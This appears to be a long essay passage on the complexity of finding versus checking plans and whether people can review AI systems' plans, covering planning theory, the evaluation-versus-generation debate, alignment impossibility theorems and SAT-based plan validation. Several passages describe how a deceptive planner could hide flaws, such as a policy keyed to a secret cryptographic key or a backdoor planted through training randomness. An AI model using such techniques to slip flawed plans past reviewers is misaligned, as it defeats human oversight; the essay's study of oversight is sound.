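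If a partially ordered plan is judged by its worst order, the reviewer has to establish that every order is good enough, which is coNP^PP-complete. Finding a plan stays NP^PP-complete because the planner gains nothing by leaving the order open. The best order of any such plan is itself a fully ordered plan that does at least as well. NP^PP and coNP^PP are related as NP and coNP are, and nobody knows whether either contains the other. Under the rule, finding would have been harder than checking, but here the planner can avoid the difficulty by proposing only fully ordered plans, while someone who has to review a partially ordered plan can't avoid it.

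In hierarchical planning, the gap can close even without uncertainty. The planner starts from broad tasks, such as "organise a conference", and breaks them down by prescribed methods until only actions remain. A sequence of actions is a valid plan only if some breakdown produces it. Lin and colleagues show that checking a plan and finding one within a length limit are both NP-complete, provided that the limit is written in unary.

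The check is hard because the reviewer sees the actions but has to reconstruct the breakdown. If the planner also supplied the breakdown, the check would be quick, since the breakdown is the short proof that puts the problem in NP. Checking also takes only polynomial time if the methods fix the order of all steps, because it then amounts to parsing a sentence with a simple grammar.

Lang and Zanuttini (2013), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, study knowledge-based programs, which are plans whose instructions depend on what the agent carrying them out knows. In their example, a machine has three components, and the program tests a component if the agent doesn't know whether it works and repairs it if the agent knows it is broken. Suppose the agent knows that component 1 works only if components 2 and 3 both do, and that at least one of those two is broken. The agent can then infer that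 component 1 is broken, so the program repairs it without testing it.

These programs are compact because they leave reasoning to whoever carries them out. With loops, a program whose length grows only polynomially with n can take 2^(2^n) − 1 steps before it stops, which is about 1.8 × 10^19 steps for n = 6.

Checking such programs is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is finding one of limited size. To show that finding is this hard, Lang and Zanuttini turn any program into a planning problem that only that program or an equivalent one could solve. Any physical action taken out of turn makes false a fact that must stay true, and any test taken out of turn reveals a fact that must stay hidden. The new problem therefore has a valid plan exactly when the original program is valid. As in the one-action domain, the planner has no real choice, so finding a plan is at least as hard as checking one.

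EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE, and therefore than P, so both tasks are intractable whether or not P equals NP. For plans without loops, the two tasks again differ by the usual single existential quantifier ("there is").

**Domains that list every state.** The gap can also close, or nearly close, when both tasks are easy. Checking is easy if a domain lists every state, and Goldsmith and colleagues report that finding a plan also takes polynomial time if the plan can react to the current state. The planner can work backwards from the last step. In the sand-castle domain, the best last step is to build, which succeeds with probability 0.5 with a moat and 0.25 without one. Building is also best with two steps left, and the chances of success rise to 0.6875 and 0.4375. With three steps left and no moat, digging gives 0.5 × 0.6875 + 0.5 × 0.4375 = 0.5625 and building gives 0.25 + 0.75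 × 0.4375 = 0.578125, so the planner builds. These five comparisons cover every three-step plan that reacts to the state.

If the plan has to be a fixed sequence of actions, the planner can't choose a different action for each state, so this method fails. Finding a plan is then NP-complete even when all states are listed, while checking one stays easy.

### Where the gap widens

If the limit on the length of a conformant plan is written in binary, finding a plan is NEXPTIME-complete, while checking one is still coNP-complete. This gap doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, because NEXPTIME is provably larger than coNP. But it is misleading, because the checker's time limit grows with the length of the plan, while the planner's depends only on the problem. As Eiter and colleagues point out, the plan is part of the checker's input, and it can be exponentially longer than the problem it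 solves.

Their example of a long plan is a counter with n binary digits that starts at zero and must reach its highest value, with one action that adds 1. The shortest plan has 2^n − 1 steps. For 30 digits that is about a billion steps, which would take someone 34 years to read at one step per second.

The difference between finding and checking a plan looks more familiar when both are measured the same way. To find a plan, Eiter and colleagues' procedure guesses the whole sequence of steps, then checks it by tracking every state the world could be in after each step. This check takes exponential time in the size of the problem, and finding a plan adds only the guess. Whether guessing adds any difficulty to a task that already takes exponential time is another open question.

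Haslum and Jonsson proved in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* that finding a conformant plan is EXPSPACE-complete when there is no limit on plan length. With n facts there are 2^n states, and therefore 2^(2^n) sets of states that the world might be in. If a plan returns to the same set, the planner can remove the steps in between, so no plan needs more than 2^(2^n) steps. With five facts, this bound is already about four billion.

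With probabilities, even this bound disappears. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, reports a result by Madani, Hanks and Condon that finding a good enough plan is undecidable when nobody can observe anything while the plan runs. The chance of success can keep rising as a plan gets longer, and in general there is no length at which a planner can safely stop searching. A program that tries all plans in order of length will find a good enough one if it exists, but will run forever if none does. Evaluating any single plan still takes finite time, so the gap is between a task that always finishes and one that may not. If the plan must succeed with probability 1, however, exact probabilities no longer matter and the bound returns.

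These wide gaps are of little use to a reviewer, because they depend on plans that may be too long for anyone to read.

### Worst cases and particular problems

All these results are about worst cases, so they don't imply that finding a plan is harder than checking one for every problem. A small change to any domain is enough to make checking harder than finding.

If we add to a domain one action that is always possible and always reaches the goal, every problem in the new domain has a valid one-step plan, so finding a plan becomes trivial. But a plan that doesn't use the new action is valid exactly when it was valid in the old domain, so checking it is as hard as before.

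With the new action, a planner can immediately solve the planning problem built from a formula with 50 variables and 200 cases. A reviewer given the old 200-action plan still has to work out whether the formula is a tautology. Across all problems of this kind, finding a plan takes a single step, while checking a given plan is coNP-complete. The same change has this effect in probabilistic domains too. If the sand-castle domain had an action "buy a castle" that always succeeded, there would be a good enough plan at every θ, but evaluating a long sequence of digging and building would take just as much work as before.

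This is compatible with the NP^C rule because the rule covers all domains, including those where the planner has no shortcut. If a domain allows only one plan, finding that plan is at least as hard as checking it, but if there is an easy alternative, finding the alternative can be far easier than checking some other plan.

If the goal includes everything people care about, a sensible reviewer would reject every plan except the one-step plan. But buying a castle may cost too much, and adding a cost limit to the goal may rule out the shortcut and make finding a plan hard again. The argument is therefore no evidence that capable planners will tend to submit plans that are hard to check. It shows only that a particular plan may not have been harder to find than it will be to check, even though finding is harder in the worst case. For example, a planner may adapt a plan from a similar problem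 in almost no time, while the reviewer still has to do the whole check.

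## From "easier to check" to "people can check it"

The usual argument for having people review an AI system's plans starts from a comparison between two tasks and ends with a conclusion about people:

1. Checking a plan takes less work than finding one.
2. The AI system can find plans that reach the goal.
3. So people can check the plans that the system finds.

Even if a plan is easier to check than to find, people may not be able to check it. If a system has enough computing power to find a plan by search, and checking takes less than finding, then the system also has enough to check the plan, but this doesn't show that anyone else does. The argument also needs the premise that the reviewer has enough time, money and computing power for the check.

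Once we assume that a reviewer has the resources to check a plan, we no longer need to compare the difficulty of checking it with the difficulty of finding it. The reviewer can check the plan even if finding it would have been just as easy.

### The reviewer's budget

Suppose a plan has 10 steps, with 10 actions to choose from at each step, so there are 10^10 possible plans. Running one plan from every possible starting state takes 2^20 runs, or about 10^6, with 20 unknown facts, and about 10^18 runs with 60. The table compares these cases with two others.

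| Actions | Steps | Unknown facts | Runs to check one plan | Runs to check every plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10^6 | 10^16 | 10^10 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 10^18 | 10^28 | 10^10 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 10^18 | 10^38 | 10^20 |
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 10^6 | 8 × 10^6 | 8 |

A reviewer who can do 10^9 runs can check a plan when there are 20 unknown facts but not when there are 60, although the ratio between finding and checking is 10^10 in both ten-step cases. If 10^9 runs take an hour, the check with 60 unknown facts takes about 130,000 years. Doubling the number of steps makes the ratio ten billion times larger but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to check a plan. When there are only eight possible plans, the ratio is tiny, and the reviewer could check all of them.

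The number of unknown facts a reviewer can handle grows slowly with the budget. The reviewer's 10^9 runs are enough for 29 unknown facts, and a budget a thousand times larger is enough for 39. Software can often check a plan without running it from every starting state, but whatever method the reviewer uses has to fit the budget.

The ratio would matter if planners searched exhaustively. Suppose the planner can do 10^20 runs, a hundred billion times as many as the reviewer. If it divides them among 10^10 plans, it has 10^10 runs per plan, enough for 33 unknown facts. The reviewer can handle 29, almost as many.

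But a capable planner narrows the search. With 60 unknown facts, a reviewer would need about 10^18 runs to check the one plan submitted, while a planner that can pick out 50 promising candidates can check them all in about 6 × 10^19. Better search reduces the number of runs needed to find a plan but not the number needed to check it, so the gap helps the reviewer least when the planner is most capable.

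A check can also be technically possible but too expensive to be worth doing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models how this happens. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of having people verify the result rises when feedback is slow and experts are scarce. In the model, the pressure to automate then leads firms to use unverified work instead of waiting. This argument is theoretical rather than empirical, but it gives a reason to expect that reviewers' actual budgets will often be smaller than the largest ones they could have.

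### Who can check the plan

The value of a reviewer's approval depends on who has been able to check the plan. The table uses the same two budgets as the example (10^9 runs for the reviewer and 10^20 for the planner) and adds a case with 80 unknown facts.

| Unknown facts | Runs per check | Who can check | What approval can rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10^6 | Reviewer and planner | The reviewer's own check |
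| 60 | 10^18 | Only the planner | Trust in the planner |
| 80 | 10^24 | Nobody | A decision to take a gamble |

When the reviewer can do the check, review stops every plan that is invalid under the model, and the reviewer doesn't have to know whether the planner made an honest mistake or meant to deceive. Review can still miss problems that the model doesn't describe. With 20 unknown facts, the reviewer in the example could check more than 900 plans, and so could ask for several and choose among them.

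When only the planner can do the check, the reviewer's approval adds no evidence that the plan is valid. Random trials from some of the starting states would add little, because they rarely find a flaw that affects only a few states, and a deceptive planner could choose a flaw of that kind. But the planner can still determine whether the plan works, so the reviewer may be able to get that information, for example by having another AI system look for objections.

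When nobody can check a plan, even the planner doesn't know that it is valid. The planner may have adapted it from a similar problem or relied on a rule of thumb that usually works. The reviewer can still make useful decisions, such as whether to take the risk, postpone the plan, or limit the damage a failure could do, but these decisions don't establish that the plan is valid.

A reviewer may struggle to tell whether the planner has checked a plan or is guessing, because either way the reviewer receives a plan and an assurance that it works. Asking the planner to justify that assurance helps only if the reviewer can check the justification or has good reason to trust it.

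### The dispute over evaluation and generation

The best-known defence of the claim that evaluation is easier than generation is Jan Leike's 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike called this "a very general principle" and gave examples from formal problems, sports, consumer products, employment and academic research. Leike, then at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to do most of the research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, while people concentrated on evaluating the results.

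The most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12 in total for four reviewers. Even so, when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of the time.

This is good evidence that people can learn something useful about a piece of work in about a hundredth of the time it takes to do it, but weaker evidence that they can tell whether the work is correct. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them on average, and committees can also agree because they made the same mistake.

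Many of the other examples come from activities that exist because people can judge them easily. Leike observes that a sport is worth watching only if most spectators can tell who is winning. The formal examples include making a logical formula true, a problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check by definition. But Leike also describes products that buyers can't evaluate. Dietary supplements often lack the ingredients on the label, and finding out requires expensive laboratory equipment.

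Leike's argument includes a version of the missing premise, that people with AI assistance have an advantage over "similarly smart AI generators". If the planner and the reviewer have the same resources, checking a plan only has to be easier than finding one, because the reviewer can then check anything the planner could find by search. The premise becomes doubtful when the planner is much more capable than the reviewer and the reviewer's tools. Leike expected the method to work only up to a point, and wanted people to discard any work they could not rigorously evaluate.

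Leike also made an exception for work designed to mislead. A malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss it. Leike added that if reviewers can't safely run code before approving it, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding its flaws.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that the intuition comes from problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. As with the action that always succeeds, finding one solution is trivial, but other candidates remain hard to check.

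Paul Christiano, who developed several proposals for supervising capable AI systems, replied with the example of a pile of sand. Making a pile more than six inches tall is easy, and deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies is hard, but the person who ordered the pile can ask for a taller one. Christiano thinks people can delegate as long as they can recognise good work, even without a method for settling every borderline case.

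Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when a flaw could be anywhere and someone may be trying to hide it. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano responded that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

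The required chance of catching a flawed plan depends on whether the reviewer can recover from missing one. Suppose a reviewer has an independent 50% chance of catching each flawed plan. If a dishonest planner submits ten, the reviewer has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one and can then stop trusting the planner. But if the first flawed plan would do irreversible damage, the reviewer has only a 50% chance of preventing it. Christiano's standard therefore suits work that people delegate repeatedly and can correct later, while Wentworth's suits a plan that must not fail even once.

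One participant in the discussion pointed out that safety questions about plans often look more like coNP than NP. Showing someone a hidden harmful message proves that a plan contains one, but showing them the plan doesn't prove that it contains none. They also suggested that deciding whether some actions are the first half of an attempt to take over the world may be closer to PSPACE. This is plausible because the answer depends on what the system could do next, how people could respond, what it could do after that, and so on, as in a long game.

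In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says his disagreements with Christiano about AI come mainly from their different views of how easy checking is. He expects that most objects in his house are bad in ways he never noticed, and that manufacturers don't fix these problems because buyers don't know what to look for. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to run into the same problem.

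A commenter on the essay replied that buyers have far fewer resources than a full investigation would take and are often right not to investigate, since they want a product that improves their lives, not necessarily the best one possible. This is a fair defence of ordinary shopping. It also applies to plans if a flaw only makes a plan worse than it could have been, but not if the flaw leads to a disaster and the reviewer had no way to notice it.

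### Plans that use knowledge people lack

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, denies the missing premise for the plans he considers most important. These are plans for a "pivotal act", an act decisive enough to stop anyone else from building an AI system that would kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that if people can't already carry out such an act, the plan for it must use facts about the world that they don't know, so they couldn't work out its consequences before approving it.

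His analogy is showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the physics.

This objection differs from the one about computing power. The complexity results assume that the checker has a correct model of what each action does. In Yudkowsky's example, the reviewer has no such model, and a billion or even 10^18 runs of the wrong model would not help. The argument for review therefore also depends on the reviewer having a good enough model, or being able to test one that the planner supplies.

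Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and certainly overconfident, because it clashes with experience in research and development. Checking that a computer chip works is much easier than designing and building one. Physicists can confirm that a theory explains the known phenomena even if they couldn't have invented it. Christiano thinks checking is also easier under deliberate deception, because making hardware that seems useful but isn't would be harder than explaining why it isn't useful.

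Yudkowsky goes too far in claiming that if people can foresee all the effects of a system's actions in some area, the system is much weaker than they are in that area. With full information, a person can follow every step of a thirty-step plan that they could never have found. People in the thirteenth century could also have learned a lot about the air conditioner by switching it on.

But many of Christiano's examples depend on tests of this kind. A chip can fail on a test bench without hurting anyone, but a plan that changes the world irreversibly can't be tested safely first. The disagreement is largely about how many important plans are irreversible in this way, which complexity theory can't help answer. Experts can also miss subtle errors when nobody is trying to deceive them. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found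 the mistake.

### A person as a polynomial-time judge

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger treats the reviewer as a person who can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing harder, but who may consult AI models of unlimited ability. He then asks which problems the person and the models could solve together if training had made the models optimal.

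The person can get answers to problems far beyond P, but only by knowing that the models are optimal. Hubinger notes that knowing this is different from being able to verify an answer. A polynomial-time reviewer who knew that the planner always answers correctly could ask whether a conformant plan is valid and rely on the reply. Without that knowledge, the reviewer would have to validate the plan, which is impossible in polynomial time in general unless P equals NP. This theoretical model is useful for studying what good training could achieve, but it doesn't show that people can check what the trained system produces.

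In the discussion below the post, a critic objected to treating people as polynomial-time machines. The critic could solve small instances of NP-complete logic puzzles but could not multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. A complexity class describes how the work grows as problems get larger, while a person has a fixed amount of time.

The complexity class of plan checking is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular check is feasible. Validating a conformant plan is coNP-complete in general but easy when only ten facts are unknown. Checking a trillion-step plan with full information is in P, but no person could do it. The complexity class does indicate how quickly a feasible check can become infeasible as plans cover more of the world.

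### What the recent impossibility theorems assume

Since 2024, several papers have used complexity theory to argue that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI. Their theorems do not show this for every plan. If they did, the premise about the reviewer's budget would be false whatever the budget.

Yao (2025) proves in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying a policy's perfect safety is coNP-complete, where a policy is a rule that assigns an output to every input. From a logical formula, Yao constructs a policy that is safe on all inputs exactly when the formula is a tautology. The hardness proof for conformant plans uses the same idea, with starting states instead of inputs. Yao's proof also needs the same assumptions, namely that the policy may be as complicated as any formula and that a single harmful output makes it unsafe.

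Yao extends the result to a non-zero error tolerance, but only if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest non-zero error rate a policy can have. If a policy has 60 true-or-false inputs and every combination is equally likely, failing on one combination gives an error rate of about 10^-18. A tolerance below that allows no failures, so it still requires perfect safety.

Yao also argues that society will demand an error rate of at most 10^-9 from the most powerful systems, and that this rate is in the intractable range once systems are complex enough. But the upper end of that range shrinks exponentially as systems become more complex. With 60 inputs, a tolerance of 10^-9 would allow about a billion failing combinations, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Deciding whether a policy stays within such a tolerance can still be hard, as the PP results for plans suggest, but the difficulty comes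 from policies whose failure rates are very close to the limit.

Yao anticipates the objection that these are only worst cases, and replies that capable systems search for unusual situations to exploit, so good average behaviour offers little reassurance. This reply confuses the worst situation for a plan with the plan that takes longest to check. A reviewer may well need to know whether a plan fails in the worst situation, but that doesn't mean the plan will be among those that take longest to check. Many plans are easy to check against every situation because most of the unknown facts don't affect them.

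However, a planner could produce a hard case on purpose. Yao describes a policy that behaves badly only on inputs that depend on a secret cryptographic key, so finding the bad behaviour is as hard as breaking the encryption. The system that wrote the policy would know about a flaw that a reviewer without the key would miss. The theorems are therefore more worrying when the planner is deceptive than when it is honest but makes mistakes.

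Other papers reach stronger conclusions by considering systems whose computations have no fixed limit. They rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can take an arbitrary program and always decide a non-trivial question about what it computes. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for systems that can run arbitrary programs, and NP-hard for feedforward networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of steps.

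*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) also considers systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a system will still be safe after its next change. The verifier in these proofs must recognise every safe system, work efficiently and never be wrong. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though it may take an impossibly long time.

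A reviewer usually checks one plan of limited length in one model, which is much closer to that exception. They also don't have to recognise every valid plan. If they reject every plan they can't confirm, they will lose some good ones, but the impossibility result no longer applies.

The exception no longer applies if one of the steps is "train a more capable system and put it in charge". That step is one line long, but its consequences include everything the new system might do, such as changing itself. Validating the plan requires a guarantee about the new system, and these theorems rule out a general method for providing one.

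Even then, the new system may be an easy case. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that the question is undecidable for an arbitrary AI model, but argue that developers could build systems with proven properties by combining a limited set of proven operations. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this settles the question for individual systems but not for all the systems that self-modification could produce. That would be enough for someone reviewing a plan to build one particular system that doesn't change itself.

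*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2026) translates logical formulas into instructions with ambiguous terms, each of which has two possible meanings. Finding a consistent reading of such instructions is NP-hard, so an AI system can't always confirm efficiently that it has understood what it was told. The difficulty depends on the number of ambiguous terms. Ten terms allow 1,024 readings, which a computer can check almost instantly, and people can often resolve the ambiguity by saying what they meant.

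Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is sceptical about alignment but describes the results of Yao and Agarwal as worst-case results that don't imply every restricted system or property is hard to verify. They still count against a general procedure that could certify AI systems in open-ended use. For plan review, this means we can't promise that people will be able to check every plan a system proposes. The results leave open how many of the plans that systems actually propose people can check.

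### What no validator decides

A validator takes the goal, the model and the success threshold θ as given, so even unlimited computing power would not let it determine whether the goal is right, how much risk is acceptable, or who should bear that risk. People have reasons to decide these matters themselves, and those reasons would still hold if checking a plan were harder than finding one.

People may be unable to check a plan if they can't state its goal precisely. In Wentworth's example, he wants to buy the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values, but he can't write those values down in a form a computer could test. Even if he had a formal proof that one refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about him. More computing power wouldn't help, because the question isn't yet precise enough to compute. Großmann adds that people disagree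 about values and change their minds, and that AI systems may influence the preferences people later use to judge those systems.

In the sand-castle example, the best three-step plan succeeds with a probability of about 0.58. Validation includes calculating this number but not deciding whether it is high enough. Safety engineers often make such decisions with a curve that relates the number of deaths in an accident to the highest acceptable frequency. In the simplest version, the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths must not exceed a constant. If the constant is 0.01 deaths per year, an accident that kills ten people is acceptable at most once in 1,000 years, and one that kills 10,000 at most once in a million years. Yao uses such curves to argue that more powerful systems need stricter standards, but someone has to choose the constant.

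The threshold also depends on how many plans people intend to approve. If each plan independently has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that 100 plans all succeed is only about 37%. Yao calculates that a system with an error rate of one in a billion that makes 1,000 decisions per second would fail about every 11.6 days. Validating plans one at a time doesn't reveal this combined risk, so someone has to set a limit on it.

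Two plans can be equally likely to succeed but put different people at risk. For example, two plans for opening a floodgate might each succeed with probability 0.99, but if one fails, the operator loses a generator, and if the other fails, a village downstream floods. Both pass at θ = 0.99, and a validator that checks only whether the gate opens would rate them equally. Großmann argues that people and institutions who delegate actions to AI should remain identifiable and accountable for them, and that society should consider where the harms fall as well as the benefits. A named reviewer can help with the first of these even if they can't validate the plan. But holding reviewers responsible for flaws they could not have found would be unfair, and would probably teach them little except to reject plans.

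People can settle many of these questions before any plan exists by stating the goal, fixing θ and ruling out certain risks. Großmann argues that if nobody fixes the intention in advance, almost any harmful result can later pass as unintended. These arguments therefore support human control over aims and limits more directly than they support human approval of each plan.

Reviewing individual plans adds something when it exposes a question that the goal left out. The people who asked for an open floodgate may not have thought about the village until they saw a plan that put it at risk. The reviewer can then raise the question without validating the plan, but only if they notice that the village is in danger.

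## Giving the reviewer a solver or a simulator

Once people have settled the goal, the model and the success threshold θ, validating a plan is a calculation that reviewers can give to a satisfiability solver or a simulator. The solver looks for a starting state from which the plan fails, and can sometimes prove that there is none. The simulator runs the plan many times with random starting states and outcomes to estimate how often it reaches the goal.

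### One formula for every way a plan can fail

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, takes a logical formula and looks for values of its variables that make it true. To check a conformant plan with one, the reviewer's software writes a formula whose solutions are the failing starts. The formula has a separate variable for each fact at each point in time, such as "the gate is open after step 2", and it combines three conditions:

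1. The facts at time zero form a start that the model allows.
2. A fact is true after a step exactly if the action makes it true, or if it was true before and the action doesn't make it false.
3. The goal is false at the end, or some action's preconditions are false when its turn comes.

In the earlier example with two unknown facts, action A reaches the goal if x is true, B if x is false and y is true, and C if both are false. Let g1 and g2 stand for "the plan has reached the goal" after the first and second actions. For the plan "A, B", the formula combines these statements:

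- g1 is true exactly if x is true.
- g2 is true exactly if g1 is true, or if x is false and y is true.
- g2 is false.

If g2 is false, then g1 is false, so x is false. Then y must be false too, because otherwise g2 would be true. The only solution is the start where both facts are false, which is the plan's only counterexample. Adding C to the plan adds a variable g3, which is true exactly if g2 is true or both facts are false. The last statement becomes "g3 is false". This requires g2 to be false, which again makes x and y false, but then g3 is true. The formula has no solution, so "A, B, C" is conformant.

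*Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning* (Fang, Zhan and colleagues) notes that the formula needs one variable per fact for the start and another per fact for each step. With 40 facts and 30 steps, that makes 1,240 variables, even if there are a trillion possible starts. *Non-Deterministic Conformant Planning Using a Counterexample-Guided Incremental Compilation to Classical Planning* (Scala and Grastien) also uses a SAT solver to check plans whose actions have uncertain results.

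A short formula can still take exponential time to solve, as expected for a coNP-complete problem. Solvers are often much faster than trying every start because a single deduction can rule out many of them. In the example, deducing that x is false eliminates half the starts. With 40 unknown facts, the same kind of deduction would eliminate about 550 billion.

### What the reviewer still has to trust

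If the solver returns a starting state from which the plan fails, the reviewer doesn't have to trust the solver, because running the plan once from that state shows whether it fails.

The answer "there is no failing start" is harder to confirm, since a bug in the solver could produce it. Many solvers can therefore write out a proof, a list of deductions that ends in a contradiction. Each deduction follows by a simple rule from the formula and the earlier deductions, so a small independent program can check the proof. The reviewer then has to trust this checker and the program that wrote the formula, but not the solver.

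The program that writes the formula needs some checking, because a proof can be valid but about the wrong formula. If the formula's third condition mentioned only the goal and left out the preconditions, the plan "start the generator, open the gate" in the gate example would pass, even though it skips the charging step.

Proofs also let a reviewer benefit from the planner's computing power. In the earlier example with 60 unknown facts, only the planner had enough computing power to run the plan from every start, so the reviewer had to trust the planner to approve the plan. If the planner also supplies a proof, the reviewer only has to check the proof, and it doesn't matter whether the planner is honest.

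This works only if the proof is short enough, and unless NP equals coNP, some valid plans have no short proof. Proofs can also be enormous in practice, such as a solver's 2016 proof about colouring the numbers in Pythagorean triples, which was about 200 terabytes. Computers can check proofs of that size, but a reviewer with a modest budget can't.

### Planning by counterexample

Checking a finished plan takes one call to a SAT solver. Finding a plan adds a "there is" to the question, and a single call can't express that in a formula of reasonable size. One option is a solver for formulas that contain both "there is" and "for all". *Planning with Incomplete Information in Quantified Answer Set Programming* (Fandinno, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021) translates conformant planning into such formulas.

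Another option is to call an ordinary SAT solver repeatedly. Alban Grastien and Enrico Scala introduced a planner that does this, called CPCES, in *Intelligent Belief State Sampling for Conformant Planning* (2017). CPCES keeps a sample of starts, which is empty at first, and repeats three steps:

1. Find a plan that works from every start in the sample.
2. Ask the solver for a start from which this plan fails.
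3. Add the failing start to the sample.

Step 1 is ordinary planning with one copy of the facts for each start in the sample. If no plan works from every start in the sample, no conformant plan exists. If the solver proves in step 2 that the plan doesn't fail from any possible start, the plan is conformant.

*Counter-Example Based Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with a robot in a 5 × 5 grid. The robot doesn't know where it is and has to reach the centre (column 3, row 3). If it walks into an outer wall, it stays where it is.

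| Round | Plan | Failing start (column, row) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do nothing | (2, 2) |
| 2 | 1 east, 1 north | (2, 5) |
| 3 | 3 north, 1 east, 2 south | (4, 1) |
| 4 | 4 north, 3 east, 2 west, 2 south | (1, 1) |
| 5 | 4 north, 4 east, 2 west, 2 south | None |

The last plan moves the robot into a corner, so that its position is certain, and then to the centre. CPCES found this plan after examining four of the 25 starting positions.

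The same method can show that a problem has no solution. In an example from Fandinno and colleagues, a robot has to clean every unoccupied room but must not sweep an occupied one. Exactly one of the two rooms is occupied, and the robot doesn't know which one or whether either room is clean. This gives eight possible starting states, but two are enough to rule out every plan. In one, room 1 is occupied and room 2 is dirty, so the robot has to sweep room 2. In the other, room 2 is occupied, so the robot must not sweep it. Since the robot can't tell these cases apart, no fixed sequence of actions works in both.

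### How many starts a planner needs

*Sampling Strategies for Conformant Planning* (Grastien and Scala, 2018) explains why a small sample is often enough. In the grid, the robot's final column depends only on its first column, and its final row only on its first row. A plan therefore has to deal with five columns and five rows, and every failing start adds at least one column or row not yet in the sample. CPCES can add at most ten starts, so it needs at most 11 rounds. A 1,000 × 1,000 grid has a million starts but needs at most 2,001 rounds.

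The bound is much weaker when many unknown facts affect the same condition. If the goal depends on 30 interacting true-or-false facts, there are more than a billion combinations to cover, and the bound is no better than the number of starts. Conformant planning is still Σ2P-complete for short plans, so a method that relies on a SAT solver will presumably need a huge number of rounds on some problems.

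The number of rounds also depends on which failing starts the solver returns. Zhang, Grastien and Scala (2020), in *Computing Superior Counter-Examples for Conformant Planning*, describe a robot that has to collect three items, each of which may be in any of four places. CPCES needs ten failing starts in an unlucky run, where most of them put only one item in a new place, but four are enough when each puts all three items in new places. Their version of CPCES has the solver improve each failing start until it covers as many new possibilities as it can. On the "bomb in the toilet" problems that both versions solved, this reduced the average number of rounds from 61 to 3 and the average time from 96 seconds to 4.

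Zhang later chose a set of important starts before the first round. On many problems, CPCES then needed only two rounds, one to find the plan and one to confirm it. One problem with three items in an 8 × 8 grid went from 65 rounds and 196 seconds to 2 rounds and 8 seconds. The approach helped little on some other problems and slowed a few down, because planning for many starts at once can be hard.

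Once a start is found from which the current plan fails, Fang and colleagues' planner repairs the plan by inserting actions instead of planning again from scratch. On a problem with about 10^16 starts, it considered only 84 of them and finished in 24 seconds. With a limit of one hour per problem, it solved 989 of 1,179 benchmark problems, while the next best planner solved 784.

A small sample can also help explain a plan. In the empty 5 × 5 grid, Grastien and Scala observe that any plan that works from two opposite corners works from every cell. They call such a set of starts a basis. If someone proposes a simpler plan that isn't conformant, it fails from at least one start in the basis, and when the basis is small, a person can look for that start by hand.

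In *CPCES*, Grastien and Scala present this as a general advantage, since the sample serves as a justification for the plan. But the sample is better at explaining why the plan is complex than at showing that it is valid. The reviewer can conclude that a plan is conformant because it works from two corners only if they know that the two corners are a basis. This is easy to see in an empty grid, but not in general. Grastien and Scala's 2018 paper reports that deciding whether a start can be dropped without letting in new plans is PSPACE-complete, even if all the starts fit on a list. Running a given plan from every start on that list would be much easier. A reviewer is therefore better off with a solver's proof than with a planner's claim that a few starts represent all the others.

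### How the time divides between planning and checking

CPCES spent 2,094 seconds finding plans and 9 seconds looking for starting states from which they failed, on the hardest problem for which Grastien and Scala's 2018 paper gives both times. It went through 76 rounds, so the average check took about an eighth of a second. A reviewer who received the final plan would have to repeat only the last check. That check may have taken longer than average, because proving that no failing start exists tends to be harder than finding one. But even if it took all 9 seconds, checking the plan was more than 200 times faster than finding it.

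Planning took so long because the sample had grown to 75 starts, and the planner had to keep a copy of the facts for each. On easy problems with small samples, finding failing starts often took longer than planning. In one coin-collecting problem, it took 0.26 seconds, while planning took 0.16. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the original version of CPCES spent between 2% and 45% of its time finding failing starts, depending on the type of problem.

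Better planners spend a larger share of their time on checking. On a set of problems about disposing of items, Fang and colleagues found that the original CPCES spent 8% of its time on checking, while their own planner spent 84%. Their planner was about 120 times faster overall but only 11 times faster at checking. This fits the earlier argument that better search speeds up finding plans more than it speeds up checking them.

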